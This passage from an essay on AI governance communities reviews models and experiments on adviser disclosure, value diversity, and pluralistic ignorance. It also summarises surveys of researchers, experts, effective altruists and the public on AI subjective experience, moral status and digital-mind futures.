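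This result holds only if the listener is unsure of the adviser's leaning and the leaning is large enough to damage communication once it is known. Li and Madarász find that secrecy lets the more biased kind of adviser communicate more precisely. Secrecy may do the same for the less biased kind if the two kinds lean in different directions.

Disclosure can still help. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to share the ministry's goals exactly or to want a limit 0.6 higher than the ministry does. If she must disclose which, the ministry can follow her advice in the first case and ignore it in the second, and its average loss is 0.042. If the ministry cannot tell which kind of adviser it has, one who wants a higher limit will always ask for the highest on offer, and the ministry's loss is at least 0.057. So a disclosure rule helps most when it separates advisers the ministry can trust from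 extreme ones it should ignore.

Disclosure can also change how people interpret silence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) models an expert who may know nothing about the question. A decision-maker who knows that the expert wants a high action will suspect that silence hides a fact that supports a lower one, and will choose a lower action. If the expert was silent out of ignorance, this correction is a mistake, and it can leave the decision-maker worse off when the expert's bias is small. Clara could face this problem if the ministry asked whether a system was dangerous. Once officials knew that she cared about AI welfare, they might take an honest "I don't know" as an attempt to protect the system.

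Li and Madarász's result is a good reason not to assume that disclosure always improves advice. It is a much weaker reason for Clara to keep quiet, because the model assumes that the adviser's leaning is hidden, and the ministry may already suspect hers from her grants. That would remove much of the benefit of secrecy. The model also measures only how close the decision comes to what each side wants. It leaves out the minister's need to defend the law in public and the public's claim to know who shaped it.

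### Different methods and different goals

People who want a wider range of members often cite the work of Hong and Page (2004). In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 of the highest scorers and 20 chosen at random. They argue that the random group will do better under certain conditions.

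The problem solvers in this model all search for the solution with the highest value, but they search in different ways. Each one sometimes gets stuck at a solution she cannot improve, but another may be able to improve it. The group gets stuck only when none of its members can find an improvement.

In their main computer experiment, Hong and Page placed 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver was a set of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, which it used to look ahead for a solution with a higher value. With steps of up to 12 places, ten random solvers working in relay scored 94.5 on average, and the ten best individual solvers scored 92.6. With steps of up to 20, the scores were 96.1 and 93.5. In groups of twenty, the gap shrank to about one point because the group of the best solvers was more varied.

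Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, there is some group size at which a group of randomly drawn problem solvers beats a group of the best individuals from a larger random draw. The assumptions are that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one gets stuck short of it another can make progress, and that one solver is better than all the others.

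The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem almost restates its assumptions. She compares drawing solvers at random to rolling a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty rolls will very probably include every solver, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. In 10,000 rolls, the best solver will appear more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver and get stuck in the same places. Real employers do not hire fifty people from a pool of six, and people are not exact copies of one another. Thompson also gave a counterexample showing that the theorem as published fails if two solutions can have the same value.

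This is a decisive objection to using the theorem as advice on hiring. It is less damaging to the computer experiment, which compared solvers who really were different. Thompson reproduced the experiment's results but doubted that diversity explained them. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Romaniega (2023) extends her criticism in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* and cites published replies to her, including the philosopher Daniel Singer's *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability*. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

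Even if Hong and Page are right in all these technical disputes, their model has a more basic problem for AI governance communities. All its solvers rank the solutions identically. Romaniega makes this assumption explicit and notes that it fails in politics, where people judge proposals by different values.

An example adapted from Romaniega shows what can happen when group members' values differ. Ruth and Martin are improving a bill that has four possible drafts, A, B, C and D, and both think each draft is better than the one before. Ruth knows how to turn A into B and C into D, while Martin knows how to turn B into C, so they can get from A to D only by working together. Suppose, though, that draft C introduces a protection for AI systems, and Martin thinks it is worse than B. He still knows how to write C but will not do so, and the work stops at B. If he also knows how to turn C back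 into B, he may undo what other people write.

Hong and Page's work therefore supports hiring people with different methods, but it does not show that a group gains from members with different goals. Bloomberg View's *computer models say that diversity helps companies* (2017) explains that in game theory, the field Page came from, more diverse preferences usually make it harder to find a solution everyone accepts.

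A wider range of ethical views could still help indirectly. Hong and Page accept that people's preferences may shape how they approach a problem. Someone who cares about AI suffering may check test results that others ignore for signs of it, and so notice a fault in the system that worries everybody. But a group that wants a variety of methods might get much of it from people in different professions who share ethical views. Hong and Page suggest that firms may prefer people who see a problem in similar terms but search for solutions differently, because such people can communicate more easily.

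People also cite a result about forecasts in favour of diversity. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose the true figure is 50 and two people forecast 40 and 70. Their average forecast, 55, has a squared error of 25, which is their average squared error of 250 minus the variance of 225. Romaniega points out that this does not make a wider spread desirable in itself. If the two had forecast 30 and 90, both the variance and the group's squared error would have been four times as large. The formula also requires a true figure, so it can be applied to forecasts of how many jobs AI will replace, but not to an average of Ruth's and Martin's goals, unless one treats moral opinions as estimates of a moral truth.

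### Agreeing too early

Even people with the same goal can do worse as a group when they learn each other's findings too quickly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, modelled scientists choosing between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks best, then revises her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster, but sparsely connected groups were more likely to settle on the better method.

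Suppose the familiar method works half the time and the new one 55% of the time. In a run of ten trials, the new method has about a 10% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. If all the scientists see such a result at the start, they may all abandon the new method, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If only a few see it, others will keep testing the new method and can find out that it is better.

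*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) adds that strong initial opinions can have the same effect, because stubborn scientists persist with a method after a bad result. But the variety is useful only if it eventually ends, and scientists who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later found that sparse communication helps in only some settings of the model, mainly when the problem is hard to learn about.

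For an AI governance community, this suggests letting several teams work separately for a while, for example on tests for suffering in AI systems, before they compare findings. A director might also be wise to hold back her opinion until junior staff have formed theirs. But Zollman's scientists share a goal and differ only in their beliefs about how to achieve it, so his model, like Hong and Page's, does not show that value diversity is useful.

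The models' least fitting assumption here is that people keep getting results that show which option is better. A scientist who picks the worse method sees more failures, but Martin cannot learn from any series of trials whether only humans matter. Governments also cannot try handover ten times and count the successes. On such matters, limiting communication might preserve disagreement without bringing the group closer to resolving it.

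### Waiting for others to speak

An opinion can also stay hidden in a group even when most members share it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that each person joins an activity once a certain number of others have. His main example was riots, but the same reasoning applies to stating an ethical view that seems unpopular.

Suppose ten people at an institute privately think that AI systems may matter morally. One will say so whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. Another will speak once one colleague has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to a person who will speak only after the other nine. The first person speaks, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, and those two prompt the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have spoken.

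If the threshold of 1 rises to 2 and the others stay the same, the first person still speaks, but nobody is willing to speak second. The two people with a threshold of 2 have heard only one speaker. Nine people stay silent, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and all ten still hold the same opinion.

An outsider would probably conclude that the first institute was united and that the second had one eccentric, and the people in the second might conclude the same. Social scientists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. So if few people state an ethical view, that is poor evidence that few hold it, and a norm of silence can persist even when hardly anyone wants it.

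One more speaker would change the outcome. If the institute's director, whose threshold is 9, spoke anyway, there would be two speakers. The two people with thresholds of 2 would join them, making four, and the rest would follow. This is a further reason for directors to state their views first. An anonymous survey could also correct the mistake without anyone going first.

However, ten people speaking would not prove that all ten believed what they said. People sometimes misstate their views under social pressure, which Kuran calls preference falsification, so the same chain reaction that reveals a hidden majority could also make a minority view look like the majority's.

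Granovetter's basic model also assumes that everyone can see how many people have spoken and that thresholds stay fixed, and both assumptions fit AI governance badly. If Ball is right that people mention the end of human primacy only in whispers, members of the same community will have heard different numbers of colleagues mention it. Thresholds are also likely to depend on what happens to the people who speak first. If the first speaker at the institute loses her grant, the colleague who was waiting for two others may wait for five.

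## Surveys: what people working on AI believe about moral status and the future

An anonymous survey is the simplest way to find out how many people share an opinion that few of them state. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts, partly because many opinions about AI safety exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at laboratories and shared offices.

Larger surveys have covered machine learning researchers, technical safety researchers, effective altruists, specialists on digital minds and the US public. These groups overlap with AI governance communities, but none of the surveys was designed to represent governance staff. Respondents answered between late 2022 and early 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that their opinions may have changed.

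### When AI systems might have experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. The survey defined subjective experience as having a first-person perspective on the world, including perceptions such as sights and sounds and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

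In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed a smaller and more specialised group of 67 people in February and March 2025. They recruited participants through research groups, AI organisations and professional contacts. The group included 18 people who study digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, scientists and other academics. The questions concerned only computer systems that have subjective experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

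The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability that such systems will exist.

| By when | AI researchers | US public | Caviola and Saad's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the survey | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| The next five to ten years | 25% (by 2034) | 30% (by 2034) | 20% (by 2030) |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The medians are close, but answers varied widely within each group. The AI researchers' median for 2024 was 1%, while their mean was about 12%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Some respondents had to name the year by which the probability would reach 50%, and the median answer was 2050 for both researchers and the public. They could not answer "never", which may have made the dates too early. When Dreksler and colleagues asked separately about "never", the median researcher gave it a 10% chance and the median member of the public 25%.

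The public and the researchers also disagreed about what would count as evidence that an AI system is conscious. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. If an AI system did such work well, many members of the public might conclude that it was conscious, but most researchers would not.

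### Whether AI systems would matter morally

Dreksler and colleagues asked whether people would care about a conscious AI system, which forecasts like these do not show. They told respondents to imagine a system that they were confident had subjective experience. This mostly removes the effect of differing forecasts, yet researchers and the public were each divided over whether such a system's welfare deserves protection for its own sake. Support for protecting it was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

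Researchers and the public were both more willing to give AI systems duties than rights. Large majorities thought that a system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. More people agreed than disagreed that it should have some safeguards, such as respect and legal protection. Voting, citizenship, autonomy and "computing rights", such as access to energy and maintenance, had the least support. Among the public, 49% favoured computing rights, compared with 35% of researchers.

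This is good evidence that disagreement about AI welfare is partly moral, though the question left some relevant facts open. A system that could see but never suffer would meet the survey's definition, so Ruth, who cares about suffering, might vote against protecting it without agreeing with Martin. Other respondents may have feared that protecting AI systems would endanger people.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would have to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 65% for researchers and 67% for the public. Someone who multiplied probabilities by stakes could give it consideration at a much lower probability. In the earlier comparison of futures A and B, a 2% credence was enough to change which future was better on the impartial total view. Most respondents seem either not to reason this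 way or to think that even a little consideration can have significant downsides.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of whom were academics. Field asked whether they agreed that "Some AIs (now or in the future) may be moral patients", with welfare that we should care about. Of those who answered, 57% agreed, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral.

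The word "may" makes this statement easy to accept. Someone who sees a 1% chance that AI systems will ever matter morally could agree with it, and so could someone who is certain that they already do. People could also reject it because they think only humans count or because they are sure no machine could feel anything.

On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average support for the statement was 4.29, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry, although Field describes support as similar across professions. The gap might be real, but very few safety researchers took part. Field's breakdown by profession is consistent with a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers. That group's averages on all nine of the survey's statements are exact sevenths, so probably only seven of the eight answered. If one had switched from strong agreement to strong disagreement,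 the group's average would have fallen by more than half a point. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the same fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, so the known supporters of AI moral patienthood make up at most 6% of those contacted. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey shows that the idea has supporters well outside the safety community, but not that most AI experts accept it.

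Caviola and Saad asked their experts a narrower question, whether a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience, and most doubted it. Carl Shulman, who argues that AI systems should count morally on the basis of their preferences, is therefore in the minority even among people selected for having thought about such questions. Caviola and Saad caution that few written answers engaged with the philosophical literature defending welfare without experience, so some participants may have rejected the idea without knowing the arguments for it.

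### Which futures people want

In the Effective Altruism Survey of November and December 2022, about 3,000 people rated the causes that the movement should support. One item stated that most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that, of those who responded to it, 27% agreed and 43% disagreed.

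In a later round, according to the survey team, about 22% agreed with the statement and 47% disagreed. Support may not have fallen, since the team also found that average agreement rose very slightly between 2022 and 2024. The safer conclusion is only that opponents of the statement outnumber supporters in the movement as a whole, by somewhere between three to two and two to one.

Agreement was more common than in the wider movement among the people most concerned with AI. In the later figures, 37% of those who rated AI risk a top priority agreed with the statement and 30% disagreed. Among the most highly engaged effective altruists, 33% agreed and 34% disagreed. An AI governance organisation that recruits from these groups is therefore likely to have a much larger share of members who hold this view than the wider movement does, but its members are still likely to disagree with one another.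 The figures do not show whether people start working on AI because they care about digital minds or come to care about them through the work.

Elsey and Moss found that people who agreed with this statement were also more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, that it is reasonable to be roughly neutral about risk, and that interventions with a low chance of a very large effect deserve support. The correlations between answers to the four statements ranged from 0.21 to 0.47, so the views are related, but agreeing with one does not reliably predict agreeing with another.

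The digital minds statement combines several questions. People might disagree with it because they think AI systems will never feel anything, expect there to be few of them, or give their welfare little weight. Someone could also agree with it without believing that AI systems will matter. In future B, which has a trillion AI systems, they account for most of the expected welfare if the chance that they matter is above 8%. A person who was 90% sure that they did not matter could therefore agree with the statement about such a future, and might still oppose handing over power to them.

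Even when effective altruists disagree about digital minds, they share many priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that, for each cause on the list, at least half of respondents in 2024 thought it should receive significant resources.

In spring 2024, AE Studio, an organisation that works on neglected approaches to AI alignment, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on two online forums. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that both groups gave little weight to tradition. The effective altruists valued compassion more, while the alignment researchers tended to value liberty more. Only four of the alignment researchers and two of the effective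 altruists called themselves conservative.

These results are relevant to the complaint that the safety community is too homogeneous. People who read the same forums and share a distrust of tradition may still disagree about liberty, which could affect how they judge AI regulation. But almost nobody in either sample would probably speak up for conservative moral views if a discussion overlooked them. AE Studio's method would miss people who don't read the forums, such as many government officials, so the samples probably understate the variety of views among people who work on AI policy.

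Field asked experts when we should build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The choices ranged from never to as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry gave more varied answers. Preferences were closely linked to beliefs about control. On the same five-point scale, people who wanted this technology soon averaged 3.4 for the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

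So people may disagree about how fast to build advanced AI in large part because they forecast different risks. Opinions on moral patienthood, by contrast, had little connection with the other beliefs Field measured. If that holds in larger samples, a colleague's fear of an AI catastrophe would reveal little about whether she thinks AI systems could matter morally.

Dreksler and colleagues asked what developers and governments should do about AI systems with subjective experience. Each respondent saw seven of fourteen statements, chosen at random.

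| Statement | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| Developers should start adopting safeguards now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |
| Governments should ban such systems | 66% disagreed | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate them now | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
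| Governments should never regulate them | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |

The public was more cautious, but most people in both groups rejected a future with no regulation. The broad support for safeguards is harder to interpret, because the statement did not specify what the safeguards would prevent or whom they would protect. Ruth could support them to prevent AI suffering, while Martin could support them to protect humans.

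Wording may affect support for a ban too. Dreksler and colleagues, who asked about AI with subjective experience, note that bans and similar restrictions got more public support in an earlier survey about AI sentience. This may be because "sentience" suggests suffering more strongly than "subjective experience" does, but the samples or the other questions could also explain the difference.

Caviola and Saad's experts were divided over a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give society time to prepare. Opponents worried that it would delay digital minds until the stakes were higher. The experts also did not agree on whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, and the answer makes a large difference to whether someone with the impartial total view should want to create them.

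The experts also disagreed about whether protecting AI systems would help or hinder AI safety. Some thought well-aligned systems would need less coercive control, which would be better for the systems as well. Others pointed out that monitoring and shutting down AI systems might harm them, or that protections could make them harder to control. People with these opposing expectations could disagree about a safety rule even if they gave AI welfare the same weight.

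### What members think their colleagues believe

To detect pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people both what they believe and what they think others in their group believe. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* gives some reason to expect a mismatch between the two, because its organisers had found that people held very different impressions of the alignment community's views.

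AE Studio compared people's views on several topics with their peers' predictions of those views, and found large errors. Only about 25% of the effective altruists agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, but they predicted that more than 40% would. On average, they predicted that others would rate work on AI risk 4.43 out of 5, but the average rating was 3.84. Alignment researchers wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years. They were much better at predicting which research methods their colleagues found promising.

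AE Studio noticed that the effective altruists' predictions matched the movement's spending more closely than they matched its members' opinions. Members may have assumed that everyone shared the large funders' priorities. If so, a funder like Clara could make her ethical views seem more popular than they are without asking anyone to agree with her.

But the guesses may have been more accurate than they look. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, citing larger surveys of effective altruists, argued that highly engaged members favour long-term causes and less engaged members favour others. Respondents asked about "the community" may have pictured the highly engaged members they meet at conferences and described them correctly. Elsey and Moss also found that 46% of their respondents considered effects on the very long-term future the most important consideration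 in doing good. Their question was about ethics rather than the movement's strategy, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests how much an apparent error can depend on the sample and the wording.

Caviola and Saad asked the experts they surveyed to guess their own field's median estimate of how likely digital minds are by 2040.

| Group | Average guess | Actual median |
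|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts (18) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, scientists and other academics (20) | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters (7) | 30% | 15% |

The AI research and policy experts are the group closest to an AI governance community, and their error was too large for chance to explain easily. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure might discourage people from saying they expect digital minds soon, which would make this opinion seem rarer than it is. That would be pluralistic ignorance of the kind Granovetter's model can produce. But Caviola and Saad also suggest that people with this opinion may have been more likely to take the survey.

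If, hypothetically, 30% of a profession expected digital minds by 2040 and were three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, they would provide about 56% of the answers. Colleagues who correctly guessed 30% would then appear to have badly underestimated support for the view. One of Caviola and Saad's participants similarly noted that the right answer depended on who from each field took part.

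The larger survey by Dreksler and colleagues found less sign of a hidden opinion. When asked for the year in which AI subjective experience would reach a given probability, both researchers and the public accurately guessed their own group's answers. On other measures, they tended to think people expected it earlier than they did, the opposite of what would happen if people were hiding such expectations.

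These comparisons mostly concern forecasts and priorities, so they are indirect evidence about whether people misjudge one another's ethics. Researchers could test this better by asking governance staff whether the law should protect an AI system for its own sake if it could suffer, what share of their colleagues would say yes, and whether they had ever told a colleague their own answer. If most staff supported protection, thought few others did, and had never told a colleague their view, silence would be a likely cause of the mistake.

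### Private answers and public statements

Even an anonymous survey may not capture what people really think. One participant in a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers, for fear of looking strange or making the community look strange. The participant believed the survey was anonymous and answered honestly despite the worry, but others with the same worry might have chosen more conventional numbers.

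Recent reading and discussion can also influence respondents. *Survey of AI safety* reports the opinions of people at an AI safety gathering. In the comments, someone involved accepted that recent reading had probably swayed some attendees, but thought that many had completed the survey before looking at the memos written for the event, and that the effect was smaller than a critic had suggested.

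People who answer honestly in private may still say something else at work. *What do staff at CEA believe?* describes a survey of about 30 staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement. Most did not think that colleagues would stigmatise them for their views on which causes matter most, but a few did. This is mildly encouraging, but these staff discuss such priorities as part of their work, so the survey is only weak evidence of how a laboratory or a ministry would treat someone who announced that AI welfare might outweigh human welfare.

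People may also leave out their ethical views for strategic reasons. *Key EA decision-makers on the future of EA* reported in 2023 that a group of influential effective altruists mostly agreed that people should do most AI safety outreach without presenting the movement's ideas. Their average score was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. They might have thought that the case for AI safety does not depend on those ideas, or feared that the ideas would put listeners off, but the score does not show which.

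Researchers could measure how far public statements depart from private opinions by randomly promising half the respondents anonymity and telling the rest that colleagues would see their names beside their answers. If 40% of the anonymous group but only 25% of the named group said that AI systems could matter morally, publicity would have reduced the share willing to say so by 15 percentage points. Researchers would have to count separately the people who refused to take part once they learned that their names would appear, since refusing is also a way to avoid stating a view.

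## Experiments: how groups behave when members disagree morally or disclose their leanings

A survey could show that many people hide their ethical views without showing how colleagues treat someone who states them. Psychologists and economists have studied that treatment by having people argue, bargain and advise one another. Most of their participants were students, members of the public or employees of ordinary companies, so the results apply to AI governance groups only by analogy.

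### Moral conviction

The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term "moral conviction" for a person's belief that her attitude on an issue reflects her core sense of right and wrong. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate, for example, how much their feelings about abortion are connected to their core moral beliefs, on a scale from 1 to 5. They do not decide in advance which issues are moral. Two people might oppose the same AI bill equally strongly, one because she thinks supporting it would be morally wrong and the other because she thinks it would waste money.

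Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) ran four studies to test whether moral convictions have effects that other strong opinions lack. On abortion, capital punishment, marijuana and nuclear power, people with stronger moral convictions wanted to keep more distance from anyone who disagreed, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of opinion strength. When participants expected to meet someone who supported abortion rights, those who disagreed out of moral conviction also kept physically farther away.

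The fourth study is the closest to committee work. Small groups of students had to agree on a procedure for settling an issue, but didn't have to settle the issue itself. Under Skitka's plan for the experiment, a group finished when everyone accepted a procedure as binding, when everyone agreed that they would never find one, or when an hour had passed.

Groups whose members disagreed were less cooperative and more tense when the issue was a matter of moral conviction. But even groups whose members agreed found it harder to settle on a procedure for deciding a moral issue. An institute that recruits only people with the same ethics might therefore have more pleasant meetings without finding it any easier to agree on how to make decisions.

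Later research suggests a reason. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment about giving money to a charity whose aims either matched or opposed the participants' views on abortion. Only some participants had a say in the decision. Participants thought it fairer to have a say, but for those with strong moral convictions about abortion, whether the decision itself seemed fair depended only on which side the charity took.

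People with stronger moral convictions also tend to see their positions as more objectively true. Across three studies covering 21 issues, Skitka and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 between the two, so conviction accounts for about a quarter of the variation in perceived objectivity. People who regard their position as a fact may see little reason to let a vote overrule it.

Researchers can't randomly assign people deep convictions, so much of this evidence is correlational. People who see an issue in moral terms may differ from others in ways nobody measured. The reviewers also helped develop the approach they are reviewing. They mention one study that found no relationship between moral conviction and prejudice, and point out that it didn't account for whether the targets of the prejudice agreed with the participants.

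Students who meet for an hour have little reason to protect a working relationship, but think tank staff will need each other's help next week. Colleagues also usually have procedures in place before an argument starts. The finding about losing seems more likely to carry over. Sunstein expects people to tolerate losing a decision partly because they may win another, but Martin might never accept a decision to give AI systems lasting authority, however carefully the committee listened to him. A committee would do better to choose its procedure before it knows which moral issues will come up.

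Stating an ethical view could also turn a technical issue into a moral one. Psychologists describe how someone may come to see eating meat as a moral issue after connecting it with her belief that killing is wrong. If Ruth says that deleting a failed AI system might be a kind of killing, colleagues who thought they were discussing storage costs may start to see deletion as a moral issue too. The evidence that people moralize issues by making such connections is mixed. Skitka and colleagues find more consistent support for the role of strong emotion, which suggests that a calm note about AI welfare is less likely to have this effect than a disturbing video.

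### Opposition to AI whatever the consequences

Some members of the public already see AI as a moral issue. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues study their attitudes in a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first analysed nearly 70,000 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms.

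They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use. Most opponents said that better consequences would not change their minds, that the amount of use made no difference, and that their objection applied universally. People who moralised one use of AI also tended to moralise others, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a general moral attitude to AI.

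Some participants returned 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI could benefit them. Each standard deviation increase in their earlier moralisation score was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use. Because the scores came first, the task cannot have caused them. But people who moralise AI may also have less practice with it or enjoy it less, and either could explain part of the difference.

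The people who moralised AI typically gave practical reasons for opposing it. This makes it more plausible that Clara, the grant-maker, could sincerely believe she objected to the limit on copies only because it would be hard to enforce. A ministry could ask her whether her advice would change if enforcement were easy, much as the survey asked opponents whether better consequences would change their minds.

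Someone who gives an answer that ignores consequences can still be reasoning. Opponents may not believe that AI could ever be as safe as the question asks them to assume. Others may accept a constraint, as Ball does with individual autonomy. Inzlicht also has a leaning. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI "normal technology" and complains that some people refuse to examine their strong opinions about it. Readers who know this can take it into account when they judge his team's interpretation.

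The results probably apply more to the public that governance groups have to persuade than to the groups themselves. People who forecast the effects of AI for a living are used to being asked what would change their minds. But a campaigner who promises opponents of AI companions that new safety tests will answer their concerns may be addressing reasons those opponents would give up without changing their position.

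### Value diversity in working teams

Experiments on moral conviction mostly bring strangers together for a short time. *Why Differences Make a Difference* (Jehn, Northcraft and Neale, 1999), by contrast, studied 92 established work groups at a household removals company. It measured value diversity separately from informational diversity, meaning differences in members' knowledge and experience.

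Informational diversity went with better performance, largely because members who knew different things argued more about how to do the work. Value diversity went with lower satisfaction, less commitment to the group and a weaker intention to stay. Groups also gained more from their varied knowledge when members had similar values. This fits the formal models, in which groups do better when members use different methods but share goals.

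*The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines results from more than 600 reports. The average correlations between diversity and performance were positive but below 0.1, so diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in team performance. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex or creative work. These results give little reason to expect large gains or losses from diversity in general. The meta-analysis treats demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity separately, but its cognitive category is broader than value diversity, so it cannot show whether differences in goals have the harmful effects that Jehn and colleagues found.

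How a group handles its disagreements may matter as much as how many it has. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues assigned groups of four students to one of four conditions, with 12 groups in each. Dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives, while recapitulating the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives. The experiment was small and did not concern moral disagreement. Still, a chair could easily use recapitulation by restating how Ruth's and Martin's concerns bear on each clause before moving on to the next.

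Members of a removals crew may disagree about whether speed or care matters more, but they all agree that the furniture should reach the new house. A group that advises on AI often has to help choose the goal itself. If all its members hold the human-centred view, they may write an excellent report on keeping humans in control without ever asking whether AI systems could have interests. Supervisors with the same values would not mark the group down for that omission.

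The finding about people's intention to stay is more worrying for governance groups. If differences over goals make members want to leave, those in the minority are likely to go first, since they lose most of the arguments. An institute that recruited two people with Ruth's views and eight with Martin's might have only people who agree with Martin a few years later, without ever deciding to exclude anyone. It would have to check who was leaving as well as whom it hired.

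### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

In the formal models, disclosure can make advice worse even when adviser and listener both reason perfectly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested what ordinary people do. Students guessed the value of the coins in a series of jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from another student who had examined it more closely.

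The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others earned more if it was high. Advisers with a bonus for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those with a bonus for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about the bonus, and about $24 when they did.

The average guess was about $17 when the bonus was secret and $18 when the guesser knew about it. Disclosure led guessers to take about $6 off the advice instead of $3, but it also made the advice $4 higher.

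Cain and colleagues suggest two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because listeners have been warned. The same three researchers found further evidence that disclosure can do harm in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Other experiments found different results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found, as their title puts it, that *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found another drawback of disclosure in *The Burden of Disclosure*. Listeners trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing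 might look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

A moral view, like a financial interest, can influence advice without the listener knowing. Clara wants a looser limit on copies regardless of the evidence about enforcement, just as the paid advisers wanted high guesses regardless of what was in the jar. Once she tells the ministry that she gives weight to AI welfare, officials have to work out how much to correct for it. She may also feel free to argue harder because she has warned them.

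The comparison fails in other respects. The advisers' bonus was not evidence that a jar contained more money, but Clara's moral view might be right. If it is, officials should not simply subtract her concern for AI systems from her advice, because that would treat AI welfare as worthless without considering whether it is. They also cannot compare her with an adviser who has no moral view, since Martin's advice depends on one too. One benefit that Sah and Loewenstein found does not apply either, since Clara cannot turn down a conviction the way an adviser can turn down a bonus.

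It is hard to predict whether advisers with moral views would exaggerate more or less than the students. Someone who thinks of herself as principled may be ashamed to distort the facts. But Skitka and colleagues cite research in which people tolerated lying, and even violence, when it achieved ends they considered morally right.

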